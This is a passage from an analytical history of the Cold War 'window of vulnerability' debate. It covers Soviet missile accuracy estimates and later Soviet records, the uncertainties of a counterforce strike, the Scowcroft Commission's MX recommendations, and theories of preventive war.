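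Congress had a more careful analysis available before the SALT II debate. In January 1978 the Congressional Budget Office estimated American losses separately for different Soviet missile accuracies, the quantity on which the dispute depended. If accuracy was no better than 1,500 to 1,200 feet (about 460 to 370 meters), Soviet missiles could probably destroy 40 to 60 percent of the American land-based force. If a later generation reached about 600 feet (180 meters), the figure could exceed 90 percent by the mid to late 1980s, though with a 5 percent chance that the attack would destroy only 75 percent. Robert Soule, who wrote the analysis, used larger warheads and harder silos than the worked example does, so the close agreement at 370 meters is partly luck.

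In 1985 the agencies raised their estimate of the SS-19's CEP from 0.12 to 0.21 nautical miles (about 220 to 390 meters), according to a history that Podvig cites. On the assumptions in the table, the expected damage from two warheads falls from 89 to 55 percent. Gordon reported in *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19* that key intelligence officials no longer believed the missile was accurate enough to threaten American silos in a first strike.

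Keller's *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* explained that the agencies watched the same Soviet missile tests but interpreted them differently. A former national security official told Keller that the change "shakes my confidence in our ability to know what the Soviets are doing." The revision did not settle whether a Soviet strike could have destroyed the American missiles, because the SS-19 was only part of the threat. The SS-18s alone carried enough warheads to aim three at every Minuteman silo.

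### The Soviet records

Vitalii Kataev was a senior adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry from 1974 to 1990. His papers, now at the Hoover Institution, include copies of official documents and notes made at the time, which list the number of missiles deployed each year and their measured accuracy. Podvig used the papers to check the American estimates.

The first Soviet MIRVed missiles had a CEP of 650 to 700 meters. The American estimate of 470 meters already overstated their accuracy, and the revision to 400 meters after Team B increased the error. The improved missiles that entered service from 1979 had a CEP of 350 to 430 meters, compared with American estimates of 220 to 280 meters. The Soviet Union did not decide to develop missiles accurate to 220 meters, the SS-24 and a later version of the SS-18, until 1983, and it first deployed them in 1988.

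The Soviets had enough warheads for such a strike. Kataev's figures for 1983 list 278 improved SS-18s with ten warheads each and 330 improved SS-19s with six each, or 4,760 warheads on those two types alone. Aiming two at every Minuteman silo would have used fewer than half of them.

Podvig recalculated the effect of a two-warhead attack for each year, using the actual forces and accuracies. He found that by 1991 the Soviet Union had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had reported ten years earlier. The agencies' mid-1970s forecast of a serious threat in the mid to late 1980s was closer to the truth than the later, more alarming ones.

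He also concludes that the Soviet force could never have destroyed most of the Minuteman force, which is too strong. If the Soviet force only just reached the reported level in 1991, it could by then have destroyed about three-quarters of the silos in theory. For the early 1980s, assuming half-megaton warheads, the formula gives 49 percent with a CEP of 430 meters and 63 percent with a CEP of 350 meters. Such an attack would have destroyed about half of the land-based force without disarming it, leaving around 400 or 500 missiles.

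Podvig's method has several limits, which do not all bias his results in the same direction. The Soviet documents recorded a "maximum error" rather than a CEP. This was 2.7 times the standard deviation of the misses, or about 2.3 times the CEP, so he divided by 2.3 and rounded. The conversion is sound if the misses were normally distributed.

A more serious problem is that the test flights, from Baykonur in Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka peninsula, covered about 6,300 kilometers, while a wartime flight between Soviet and American missile bases would have covered 8,000 to 9,000. Podvig lacked the details to correct for the difference. Missiles are usually less accurate over longer ranges, so the wartime CEP would probably have been larger than his figures, which would strengthen his conclusion.

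Podvig also used a simple damage model. He took the blast pressures from *US Nuclear War Plan* (2001), a study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that also tracks nuclear arsenals, and assumed 85 percent reliability and no interference between warheads. With the American figures for accuracy and yield, the model reproduced the results in the intelligence estimates, so it does not explain the disagreement. But Podvig warns that simple models tend to underestimate what an attacking force could do, citing John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin's 1976 article "Strategic Vulnerability: The Balance between Prudence and Paranoia." The real damage could therefore have been higher than his curve shows, which would weaken his conclusion.

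One official's papers are limited evidence for such a large claim, but the American revision of 1985 supports them. Analysts who had never seen the Soviet documents estimated the SS-19's accuracy at 390 meters, in the middle of the Soviet range of 350 to 430 meters.

The records also weaken the calculations, supplied by T. K. Jones and publicized by Nitze, of what each side would have left after a nuclear exchange. These calculations depended on how well Soviet silos would withstand American warheads. American estimates put the silos' hardness at 5,000 psi and sometimes at 15,000 or more. According to Kataev's figures, no Soviet silo exceeded 1,500 psi even in 1985, and about 40 percent could withstand no more than 150 psi. After an American first strike in 1979, the Soviet Union would have had about 300 ICBMs left, some 40 percent fewer than American intelligence believed.

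### What the formula leaves out

Bunn and Tsipis, who did not have the Soviet records, accepted the American accuracy figures and asked how much a Soviet planner could rely on calculations based on them. They first assumed two 550-kiloton warheads per silo, a CEP of about 260 meters, and silos hardened to 2,000 psi. They then changed the assumptions one by one to be less favorable to the attacker.

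| Assumption | Minuteman silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Every missile and warhead works | 86% |
| 75 percent of them work (the assumption in every row below unless stated) | 72% |
| CEP is 10 percent worse than expected | 66% |
| Reliability is 10 percent lower than expected | 67% |
| Effective yield is 25 percent lower than expected | 66% |
| Silos are 20 percent harder than expected | 68% |
| Warheads interfere slightly with one another | 65% |
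| Slight interference, and some missiles escape between waves | 56% |
| Slight interference, with accuracy, reliability, yield and hardness all unfavorable | 45% |

The 72 percent result agreed with the 70 to 75 percent that the Joint Chiefs of Staff were using. None of the changes behind the other rows is extreme. They are unlikely to all occur together, but Bunn and Tsipis calculated that any two unfavorable technical variations, combined with slight interference, would bring the result below 55 percent.

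Even the 45 percent figure holds only if the warheads scatter around the silo itself. They may instead scatter around a point some distance away, which Bunn and Tsipis call the bias. A mapping error that puts one silo 20 meters south of its true position will probably misplace the neighboring silos in the same way. Errors in the map of the earth's gravity, or a strong wind over one missile field, will also push many warheads in the same direction. Random errors tend to average out over 2,000 warheads, but a shared error does not, because it affects every warhead in the group. A bias below about 100 meters would hardly matter. A bias of 0.15 nautical miles, about 280 meters, would reduce the 72 percent figure to 50 percent and the 45 percent figure to 31 percent.

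A second warhead may not survive the explosion of the first, a problem analysts call fratricide. If both warheads arrive together, radiation from the first to explode will destroy the other. A warhead that arrives several seconds later meets a fireball and winds that could hold a two-ton boulder in the air. It then has to pass through the debris at about six kilometers per second, so a particle weighing a few grams would probably destroy it, and dust would wear away its nose and send it off course. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that the more dangerous particles would take up to 20 minutes to fall to the ground. Their figure of 65 percent assumes that the waves are ten minutes apart, that only 5 percent of the second-wave warheads are lost, and that the reentry error doubles for the rest.

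An attacker who waits that long gives the defender time to fire. A missile climbing out of its silo moves slowly enough to pass safely through the dust. With 75 percent reliability, a quarter of the silos would receive no working warhead in the first wave, and the missiles in them could launch before the second. This is how Bunn and Tsipis reach 56 percent. The attacker could try to trap the surviving missiles by exploding warheads above the missile fields at regular intervals, a tactic called pindown, but this would take more warheads and another untested schedule.

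The Congressional Budget Office considered a quicker attack, in which two SS-18 warheads with a CEP of 1,200 feet go to each silo. If the attacker sets both to explode on the ground and counts on the second only where the first has failed, the attack destroys 54 percent of the silos. If he sets the first to explode in the air, to avoid raising debris, and the second arrives safely with split-second timing, the attack destroys 62 percent. But if the first explosion destroys the second warhead anyway, the attack destroys only 44 percent, because an airburst is less accurate and less destructive. Compared with two ground bursts, the attacker could gain 8 percentage points or lose 10, and he couldn't find out which was more likely because nuclear tests in the atmosphere were banned.

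Aiming more warheads at each silo has diminishing returns. In Bunn and Tsipis's least favorable case, a third warhead per silo raises the damage from 45 to 57 percent. The attacker would use another 1,000 warheads to destroy about 250 of the 2,100 that Minuteman carried. But an attacker could still gain by striking a small number of valuable targets. If the United States put 100 MX missiles in Minuteman silos, Bunn and Tsipis calculated, 200 Soviet warheads could destroy 770 American ones even under unfavorable conditions. They assumed that the Soviets would give accurate guidance to 100 missiles that each carried a single very large warhead. Kataev's figures for 1983 show only 30 such missiles.

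Nobody had rehearsed such an attack, and missile tests were a poor substitute. The United States typically flew 25 to 30 tests of a new ICBM and then five to ten a year. If each test gave one independent miss distance, 25 tests would leave the CEP uncertain by about 10 percent from sampling error alone, the same margin that Bunn and Tsipis allowed. American crews fired toward Kwajalein atoll in the Pacific, where the weather is unusually calm, while a real attack would have crossed the Arctic through a different part of the earth's gravity field. Soviet tests, flown over a shorter range, had a similar problem. A real attack would also have required several hundred people to act on time in circumstances that none of them had experienced.

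Engineers understood the silos even less well than the missiles. No country had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, so engineers inferred the silos' strength from structural theory and from scale models tested with chemical explosives. Atmospheric nuclear tests had produced few measurements above 200 psi, a tenth of the pressure Bunn and Tsipis assumed a silo could withstand, and the tests ended before anyone needed good data at higher pressures. A Soviet planner would also have had to guess the quality of the concrete doors on American silos from a distance.

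Leitenberg, who collected more than 40 models of nuclear exchanges, judged that most reported estimates of American losses were "very exaggerated" because they ignored these uncertainties. The same uncertainties apply to an American strike on Soviet silos, and he thought its success was equally unclear.

### Planning for the worst case

Bunn and Tsipis accepted that a defender has to assume the worst about enemy missiles whose accuracy he cannot measure. Overestimating that accuracy wastes money, but a planner who underestimates it may discover the mistake during a war. New missiles also take years to build, so the planners of the MX had to consider the Soviet missiles it would face once it was ready, not just those already in service.

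The Soviet missiles did become more accurate. Bunn and Tsipis warned in 1983 that ICBM accuracy had generally doubled about every seven years, and that if the Soviets halved the CEP, they could destroy more than 80 percent of the Minuteman force even with some bad luck. They expected this in the late 1980s or the 1990s. In Podvig's data, the CEP fell from 370 meters for the SS-18 of 1979 to 220 meters for its successor of 1988. It would have been reasonable for a planner to want the silos protected by 1990.

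Bunn and Tsipis thought that a Soviet attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90 percent of the American ICBMs. American planners had good reason to prepare for the worst case of 90 percent, but this was the best case for Soviet planners, who would be risking their own country and had to consider that the attack might destroy 50 percent or less. Bunn and Tsipis objected that Congress and the public usually heard the results of a nearly flawless attack with no mention of the uncertainty. A senator who heard that the Soviets could destroy 90 percent of the force could easily assume that Soviet leaders expected to do so.

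Soviet leaders had reason to expect much less destruction, because their own planners put the CEP of the improved missiles at 350 to 400 meters. With a CEP of 370 meters, half-megaton warheads and Bunn and Tsipis's assumptions about reliability and silo strength, the formula gives about 48 percent of silos destroyed. If accuracy, reliability, yield and hardness are all worse for the attacker by the margins Bunn and Tsipis used, it gives about 30 percent, without allowing for fratricide. A planner in Moscow who used these methods would have had to report that the attack might leave 500 to 700 American ICBMs, as well as the submarines.

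This is a problem for Nitze's argument about coercion, which required Soviet leaders to believe in their own advantage. He could have replied that it was enough for an American president to believe in it, since a president who thinks a strike would destroy his missiles might give way even to a rival who knows it would not. But then the exaggerated estimate would itself have been part of the danger, and more accurate intelligence would have been a cheaper remedy than a new missile.

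Worst-case assumptions are even less reliable for predicting when a threat will arrive. Planners can reasonably prepare for a threat that may arrive later than they assume, but a window of vulnerability exists only if the threat arrives before the remedy. The MX, the intended remedy, entered service in 1986, two years before the first Soviet missiles with the accuracy that American analysts had feared. But the MX was based in Minuteman silos, where those missiles could threaten it too.

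## How did the Scowcroft Commission answer the claim?

In its April 1983 report, the President's Commission on Strategic Forces, usually called the Scowcroft Commission after its chairman, defended putting the MX missile in Minuteman silos. The commission argued that any Soviet plan to attack the silos would also have to deal with the bombers, and that no plan would destroy both.

The Commission wrote that the Soviets "now probably possess" the means to destroy almost all of the 1,047 American ICBM silos, which held 1,000 Minutemen and the last of the older Titan IIs, using only part of their own force. This assessment went beyond even the 1981 intelligence estimate, and Soviet records later showed that it was much too high. Its only qualification was that Soviet missiles might be somewhat less accurate in a war than in tests. Some readers still took the Commission to have said that the silos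 were safe. *Notes and Comment* (1983), a column in The New Yorker, complained that the Commission had "simply erased" the window of vulnerability and expected American forces to become vulnerable only at the end of the century, if then.

The Scowcroft Commission disagreed with the alarm for a different reason. Its members thought people were wrong to ask whether the silos would survive when "viewed in isolation," a phrase that recurs throughout their report.

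### The members and their task

On 7 December 1982 the House of Representatives had voted 245 to 176 against paying for MX production. Congress also withheld money for flight tests until the administration found a more credible way to base the missile. By Miller's count, at least 30 representatives would have to change their votes.

John Deutch, an MIT dean who served on the Commission, described its purpose in a 1987 interview, GBH's *The Nuclear Age Tapes A12112-A12113 John Deutch*. He said the White House had correctly seen that no plan would pass without the approval of people Congress regarded as non-partisan. Earlier panels under the physicist Charles Townes had looked for a technical solution. Deutch thought there was none, because no way of basing missiles could at once be cheap, withstand the most determined Soviet attack and stay off public land. The Commission was to find a middle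 ground that would hold support through several administrations.

Reagan's first list, published by the Reagan Library, named 11 members, including Harold Brown. By April, Brown had become one of seven senior counselors, and William Perry, who had also served in the Carter administration, had joined the Commission. The members and counselors included four former defense secretaries (Brown, Melvin Laird, Donald Rumsfeld and James Schlesinger), two former secretaries of state (Alexander Haig and Henry Kissinger) and three former CIA directors (Richard Helms, John McCone and Schlesinger, who had held both jobs). The Commission also had a union leader, John Lyons, and a retired admiral, Levering Smith, who had directed the Navy's Special Projects office.

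Laird and Schlesinger had warned about the silos in the early 1970s, while Brown had spent years disputing Nitze's scenario. Their shared support for the report is impressive, but it doesn't mean each of them believed every part of it. Deutch said that not every member thought it essential to go ahead with the MX immediately.

### Why the question was wrong

The Commission wrote that for almost two decades Minuteman had offered nearly everything a government could want from a missile. It was accurate, quick, cheap to run and easy to command. It was also safe in its silos, even without help from bombers and submarines, because Soviet missiles could not land close enough to destroy it. Officials had since tried to recreate all these qualities with one new missile in one kind of base.

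Two other pressures favored a small number of large missiles. Arms control agreements limited launchers, which satellites can count more easily than warheads, so each side had a reason to put as many warheads as possible on each launcher. Large missiles also cost less for a given number of warheads because they require fewer guidance systems. But large missiles with many warheads are the most tempting targets. The Commission concluded that these demands together had made the problem "virtually insoluble."

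The Commission therefore dropped the requirement that the ICBMs survive on their own. It argued that a force can contribute a great deal to deterrence even if its survival depends on another force. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Brent Scowcroft, 1987*, Scowcroft similarly described the assignment as solving the ICBM problem in the context of all the strategic forces.

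### The timing argument

Only the Soviet Union's ICBMs were accurate enough to threaten American silos. To catch American bombers on the ground, Soviet planners needed submarine missiles fired from near the coast, which would arrive much sooner than ICBMs. The planners could launch all the missiles together or make all the warheads explode together, but not both.

The table uses approximate flight times of 30 minutes for an ICBM and just under 15 minutes for a submarine-launched missile. Minute 0 is when the Soviet ICBMs are launched.

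| | All warheads explode together | All missiles launch together |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine missiles launch | Just after minute 15 | Minute 0 |
| Bomber bases are hit | Minute 30 | Just before minute 15 |
| Silos are hit | Minute 30 | Minute 30 |
| Time for alert bombers to escape | Nearly 30 minutes | Under 15 minutes |
| Time to fire ICBMs after the first explosions | None | Over 15 minutes |

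If the warheads were timed to explode together, the United States would detect the ICBM launches and order its alert bombers into the air within moments. The Commission expected a very high proportion of the bombers to escape.

If the missiles launch together, more bombers are caught on the ground. But the bombers' bases are destroyed more than fifteen minutes before any warhead reaches a silo, and the president can fire the ICBMs in that time. The Commission stressed that this would be a "launch after attack," ordered after nuclear weapons had exploded on American soil rather than in response to a radar or satellite signal that might be mistaken.

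This passage may puzzle readers of the 2024 reprint by the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), because the reprint omits two sentences without marking the cut, including the one that introduces the quarter of an hour.

Under this argument, the president would not risk firing on a false alarm, but he would still have to make a hard decision in about 15 minutes, and the first submarine missiles might have hit Washington or his communications as well as the bomber bases. The Commission made communications between the president and the nuclear forces its first priority for defense spending. It claimed only that Soviet leaders should have no confidence that he wouldn't fire, which is much easier to defend than a claim that he would.

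### The attack the Commission set apart

In a footnote, the Commission described a kind of attack to which this reasoning did not apply. The Soviets might aim thousands of warheads at the missile fields without striking the bomber bases early, so no explosions would confirm the attack before the silos were hit. This description also fits the first column of the table, where the bomber bases are hit, but not early. The ICBMs and bombers protected each other only in the sense that the Soviets would have to let one of them escape.

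The Commission thought that the submarines and bombers, together with the many things that could go wrong with such an attack, would deter it. But it added the condition that the United States must have a program under way to make its ICBMs survivable in the long term, as a hedge against later threats to its other forces.

With this, the commission only partly answered the opening move of Nitze's scenario, a Soviet first strike on American missiles. It explained what forces the United States would have left, but said little about why a president would use them while the Soviets could still destroy American cities.

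The timing argument also held only as long as the Soviets needed ICBMs to destroy silos. The Commission expected submarine missiles to become accurate enough to threaten hardened targets in the 1990s, and Soviet planners could then use them against silos and bomber bases at the same moment. Stronger silos would only postpone the problem. The Commission warned that the survivability of fixed targets "may not outlast this century," even with the rest of the American forces taken into account. It thought the silos were already vulnerable, and that by the end of the century the bombers might no longer be able to protect them. *Notes and Comment* misread this as the date when the silos would first become vulnerable.

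The Commission thus described a decline that might take 17 years, not a dangerous gap of a few years. A short gap favors whichever weapon can be ready first, but a slow decline leaves time to design a better one. The Commission wanted the new missile to avoid "the uncertainties accompanying a crash program."

### The urgency that remained

The Commission saw a different problem as urgent, an imbalance that it wanted "redressed promptly." The Soviets could quickly destroy hardened military targets in the United States, such as silos and command bunkers, but the United States could not do the same to them. Of the American ICBMs, only the 550 Minuteman IIIs were relatively accurate, and they could seriously threaten only a small share of the Soviet targets. The Commission feared that in a crisis, Soviet leaders might think they could threaten or begin a limited war, perhaps against NATO, without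 facing a fully effective response.

The Commission kept much of Nitze's argument about coercion, but it based the asymmetry on what each side could destroy rather than on how much each would have left after an exchange. Like Nitze, it held that deterrence depended on what Soviet leaders believed. It conceded that the Soviets had not historically been known for taking large risks and that their weapons programs did not by themselves indicate plans for an attack. It gave no case in which the imbalance had already won the Soviets a concession.

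The imbalance was also partly temporary. The Commission supported the Trident II, a submarine missile accurate enough to threaten some hardened Soviet targets, which Miller expected in the late 1980s. The MX would be ready a few years earlier. The Commission therefore rejected one argument about a dangerous gap but relied partly on another to defend the MX, though it could reply that the MX had other uses, most importantly in negotiations.

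### What it recommended

The Commission's first recommendation was to put 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos. It believed their 1,000 warheads would not threaten stability because they were too few to attack every hardened Soviet ICBM. This was too reassuring, because the Soviets had nearly 1,400 ICBMs but carried most of the warheads on 308 SS-18s and 330 SS-19s. With two warheads for each silo, the MX force could have attacked 500 of those 638 missiles.

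The second was to design a small, single-warhead missile weighing about 15 tons, compared with nearly 100 for the MX. Full-scale development would start in 1987, and the first missiles would enter service in the early 1990s. Having only one warhead would make the missile a less tempting target, and it could travel around a military base on a hardened vehicle, which would force the Soviets to bombard a wide area to hit it. Deutch thought mobility mattered more than the number of warheads and would have accepted two per missile.

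The third was to change what arms control agreements counted. Replacing one ten-warhead missile with ten single-warhead missiles uses ten times as much of a country's allowance under a treaty that limits launchers, but no more under one that limits warheads of roughly equal yield. The Commission asked the administration to reconsider the launcher limit in its position at START, the strategic arms talks that followed SALT. It also wanted research on smaller submarines, so that the country would not depend on a few large ones carrying about 200 warheads each.

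The Commission compared the cost of its missile program with the administration's existing plan for closely packed silos, in billions of fiscal 1982 dollars.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing plan: 100 MX in closely packed silos | 5.6 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 22.9 |
| Placing 100 MX in existing silos | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 14.6 |
| Small missile and basing research | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
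| Commission's program | 4.4 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 19.9 |

The $3 billion saving depends on comparing only five years of spending. By 1988 the Commission's program would cost $1.9 billion a year more than the existing plan, and most of the cost of building and basing the small missile would come later. The Commission acknowledged significant costs after the five years. It also pointed out that a fair comparison needs equally effective programs, and their effectiveness was in dispute.

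### A bargain to save the MX

Miller called the report a recipe for acquiring the MX and "nothing more." Supporters of the MX would get their missile, while supporters of the small missile and of arms control would get promises. Each group would accept the parts it disliked. But the MX would come first, the small missile was ten years away and had few supporters in the Pentagon, and arms control depended on Moscow. Miller thought it quite possible that neither promise would be kept.

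Deutch agreed there had been a bargain. He said the MX gave conservative members of Congress something they wanted and helped produce a consensus. He did not think this discredited the program, since nothing had been built for lack of a consensus. I think that is reasonable, but it does not answer Miller's objection, which was about the order in which the parts of the bargain were delivered.

 The Commission called its three parts inseparable but proposed nothing that would stop Congress from buying the first and dropping the others.

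The Commission linked the parts mainly through bargaining. It argued that the Soviets would not give up their large missiles unless the United States had a comparable program. As an example, it cited the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, which it said came about only because the United States was building such defenses. Miller replied that the two sides had reached both SALT agreements despite large differences in their forces, and that 100 MX missiles would hardly balance more than 600 Soviet ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1983), which was much friendlier to the Commission, also noted that the Commission had not explained why the Soviets would accept new counting rules that took away their advantage.

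### Ten warheads in a vulnerable silo

Critics also objected that the Commission wanted to put the most valuable American missile in silos it had just called vulnerable. *Notes and Comment* pointed out that the MX could threaten Soviet silos and also invited an attack. The small missile had the opposite qualities, so the Commission seemed to be pursuing conflicting goals.

Deutch accepted that the MX in silos would have been destabilizing by itself. He defended it as a way to show Soviet leaders that their ICBMs could become as vulnerable as the American ones, which would give both sides a reason to reduce them. This might work over years of negotiation, but in a crisis both governments would have a reason to fire first, because each side's missiles could destroy the other's. The Commission had no remedy for that danger beyond the timing argument, which relies partly on the chance that a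 president will fire the MX within minutes.

Robert Foelber's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* (Heritage Foundation, 1983) criticized the commission from the other side. Foelber accepted that the Soviets could not destroy the ICBMs and the alert bombers at the same time, but he thought the forces that survived would be poorly suited to limited retaliation. He argued that submarines were hard to communicate with and risked revealing their position if they fired only some of their missiles, while bombers were slow and would have to be used within about eight hours, before they lost their bases. He wanted survivable ICBMs before the 1990s and noted that the first American ICBM had taken only four years from approval to deployment. In the meantime he would accept the MX in silos, because each missile carried ten accurate warheads, and 100 warheads would remain even if an attack destroyed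 90 of the 100 missiles.

Foelber identified a tension in the Commission's position. The Commission said that ICBMs were especially good at deterring limited attacks because they were prompt, accurate and easy to control, yet it relied on submarines and bombers to deter a surprise attack that would destroy the ICBMs. Its position holds if the threat of massive retaliation would deter an attack with thousands of warheads. That is plausible, since even a strike confined to the silos might have killed millions of Americans.

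### The contradiction with Reagan

Reagan had announced in 1981 that a window of vulnerability was opening, but in 1983 he endorsed a plan that left the silos as they were. He did not mention the window in his remarks of 19 April, published by the Reagan Library (1983). He said that he, the defense secretary, the Joint Chiefs and the Commission had all had to take "fresh looks at our previous positions."

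Reagan's plan to put new missiles in silos he considered vulnerable predated the Commission, because his 1981 program had also relied on existing silos for the first MX missiles. The Commission spared him an open reversal by agreeing that the Soviets could destroy the silos and by supporting most of his other weapons programs. His defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, hardly changed his argument. Testifying for the Commission's plan, he told Congress that the Soviets could launch a "very high confidence" first strike on the ICBMs with a third of their own force. If Weinberger was right about Soviet confidence, the operational uncertainties the Commission relied on would not have deterred them.

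The disagreement over missile defense was sharper. On 23 March, while the Commission was still meeting, Reagan announced a research effort meant to eventually remove the threat of nuclear missiles. Deutch said the members were surprised and that "horrified" would not be too strong a word. Two weeks later they wrote that current technology offered no real promise of defending the country against a massive attack in the twentieth century.

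Scowcroft and Deutch also disagreed with Reagan's earlier decision to drop Carter's shelters. Deutch thought Reagan had put domestic politics ahead of national security, and Scowcroft called the cancellation a mistake, according to the catalog entry for GBH's *Interview with Brent Scowcroft, 1987* (1987). The Commission conceded that the shelters would meet the need for long-term survivability reasonably well, but local opposition had made them politically difficult.

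### What happened to the program

The bargain worked at first. On 29 April Senators William Cohen, Sam Nunn and Charles Percy wrote to Reagan in support of the report, according to the Office of the Historian. They asked him to revise the American position at START, begin work on the small missile immediately and propose a "build-down," in which each country would remove two warheads for every new one it deployed. In May Congress released money for the MX. Reagan kept the Commission going until January 1984 to review progress. A September letter to Scowcroft, held by the Reagan Library (1983), proposed build-down rules that would favor small, single-warhead missiles.

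The consensus did not last. Congress restricted MX funding for fiscal 1985, and *The President's Report on Continuing the Acquisition of the Peacekeeper (MX) Missile* asked Congress to lift the restrictions. Later in 1985 Congress limited deployment in silos to 50 missiles, half the number the Commission had recommended, until the administration found a more survivable base for the rest. The Air Force then proposed putting MX missiles on trains that would leave their garrisons in a crisis.

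A Pentagon task force on the small missile, led by Deutch, concluded that mobile launchers would survive any credible Soviet attack but would be expensive. In 1987 he predicted that the country would eventually pay for them, but President George H. W. Bush ended the train program in 1991 and canceled the small missile in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Miller had been right to doubt the small missile, but arms control did better than he feared. The START treaty of 1991 limited warheads as well as launchers, and START II, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads had it entered into force. It is hard to say how much the 50 MX missiles contributed to these treaties, because Soviet leadership and policy had changed greatly by then. The Air Force retired the last MX in 2005. After the Obama administration decided to leave one warhead on each Minuteman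 III, the United States finally had the single-warhead ICBM force that the Commission had wanted, though it used the old silos and did not include the new small missile.

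## Do states attack when they see a window?

The Soviet Union never attacked the American silos. This does not refute the Committee on the Present Danger, because its members mostly expected Soviet leaders to use their advantage to make threats. It does raise the question of how governments usually behave when they hold an advantage they expect to lose.

A government starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, and a preemptive war because it believes its enemy is about to strike. A Soviet attack during the window of vulnerability would have been preventive, because Soviet leaders could expect the new American missiles to end their advantage.

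### The logic of preventive war

The political scientist Jack Levy described the preventive motive for war in his 1987 article *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*. Leaders who see their country's relative power falling may prefer to fight now rather than risk having to bargain or fight later from a worse position. Levy treated this as one motive among several, and other considerations can outweigh it.

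Decline alone does not explain war, because war is costly and some peaceful division of whatever two countries dispute should leave both better off than fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they may fail to agree on one. The rising country might gladly promise not to use its future strength, but the declining country can foresee that its rival will have good reason to demand more once it is stronger, and that no court can hold it to its word.

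Suppose two countries dispute something worth 1 in each period. The present counts as one period and the future as three, so the total value is 4, and whoever wins a war keeps all of it. The declining country has a 0.7 chance of winning now but only a 0.4 chance later. Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, minus the cost of the war.

To avoid war, the rising country can give the declining country everything in the present period, which is worth 1. Later it will concede no more than the declining country could expect to win by fighting, which is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.2 to the declining country. If the declining country expects to get that much, it attacks only if its losses from war would be less than 0.6. If it expects a worse deal later, it will accept greater losses to fight now.

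The rising country cannot offer more than 1 in the present. If its rival's chances fell only to 0.6, that offer would be enough, because waiting would be worth 1 + 1.8 = 2.8, the same as a war that did no damage. Robert Powell's 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem* showed that several explanations of war share this structure. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that no concession available now can make up for the later loss. A country with a 0.9 chance of winning both now and later has no reason to attack now, even though its lead is larger.

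In the missile debate, the declining country was the Soviet Union and the rising one was the United States, which had the MX on the way. By Fearon's logic, announcing the MX years in advance gave Soviet leaders a stronger reason to act before it arrived. A treaty can weaken this motive if it limits weapons that satellites can count, because it then limits the shift in power itself, and the declining country doesn't have to trust the rising one to be generous later.

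### The price of retaliation

A better ratio of missiles does little for an attacker whose enemy can still retaliate, because secure retaliation makes war cost far more than 0.6. Suppose in the same example retaliation would cost the attacker 100, or 25 times the whole value of the dispute. An attack then makes sense only if the chance of retaliation is below 0.6 percent, even if the war costs nothing else. Certain victory would raise that limit only to 1.8 percent.

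Nitze argued that the chance of retaliation would be close to zero because the Soviet missiles held in reserve would deter the president. His scenario required Soviet leaders to be almost certain of this. If they were 95 percent sure that he would give in, the expected loss from attacking was still 5, more than the value of everything in dispute. Nitze could answer that they only needed to threaten an attack, but a threat is less effective if the other side can see that carrying it out would be reckless.

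Kennedy seems to have reasoned this way while the United States was still well ahead. Late in his presidency, according to the National Security Archive, he heard an estimate that Soviet retaliation for an American first strike would kill 30 million Americans. He said that preemption was "not possible for us."

An Air & Space Forces Magazine article from Brezhnev's last years considered the same problem from the Soviet side. It predicted that the Soviet economy would very likely fail in the 1980s and argued that Soviet leaders knew they could not keep up if the United States decided to compete. Leaders who expect to fall behind have a motive to attack early. But the article also argued that the Communist Party could lose the loyalty of the non-Russian peoples it ruled after a serious military defeat, so Soviet leaders would probably see an attempt to exploit a fleeting advantage as "adventurism."

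### Windows that led to war and windows that did not

Stephen Van Evera argued in his 1999 book *Causes of War* that war is more likely when the balance of power is about to shift. A government that fears decline may attack, or it may cut diplomacy short and take risks it would otherwise avoid. He added that governments often exaggerate their windows, and that they can start a war over a false window as easily as over a real one.

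Japan in 1941 is among his strongest cases. The Japanese navy was about 70 percent as strong as the American navy, and its planners expected the ratio to fall to about 30 percent by 1944 as new American ships entered service. The United States had also cut off Japan's oil. Japan attacked in December, although many of its leaders doubted they could win a long war. American leaders had hoped that their shipbuilding and the embargo would restrain Japan, but both convinced Japanese leaders that time was running out.

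Van Evera also used Germany in 1914 as evidence. Russia had begun an army program that it planned to complete in 1917. According to the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, the chief of the general staff told him in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight while it still had a reasonable chance of winning.

Richard Ned Lebow concluded instead, in his 1984 article *Windows of Opportunity*, written during the missile debate, that states often do not attack when they have a window. Germany had a much better opportunity in 1905 than in 1914, because Russia had lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, but it did not attack. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and a large lead for more than a decade afterward. Some American officers favored a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but no president started one.

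Germany's decision to go to war in 1914 is hard to explain by a window alone. Russia was weaker in 1905 and just as likely to recover, so German leaders acting only on the window should have attacked then. By 1914 they were more pessimistic about the future, and the assassination in Sarajevo had caused a crisis.

Van Evera and Lebow disagree partly because they chose different cases. A historian who starts from wars will usually find somebody who feared decline, while one who starts from advantages that states did not use will find caution. Measuring how often windows lead to war would require a list of all windows, including those forgotten because no war followed. The evidence is good enough to say that a window raises the risk of war, but not by how much.

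Neither Germany nor Japan thought its enemy could destroy its cities within an hour. American restraint in the 1950s is therefore a better comparison for the Soviet Union in the 1980s, and it supports Lebow's argument.

### The alarms of 1950 and 1957

In a 1983 *Foreign Affairs* article, *Periods of Peril*, Robert H. Johnson compared the window of vulnerability with two earlier periods of danger that American experts had warned of. He considered all three to be myths that reflected American anxiety about Soviet behavior more than evidence of a Soviet plan.

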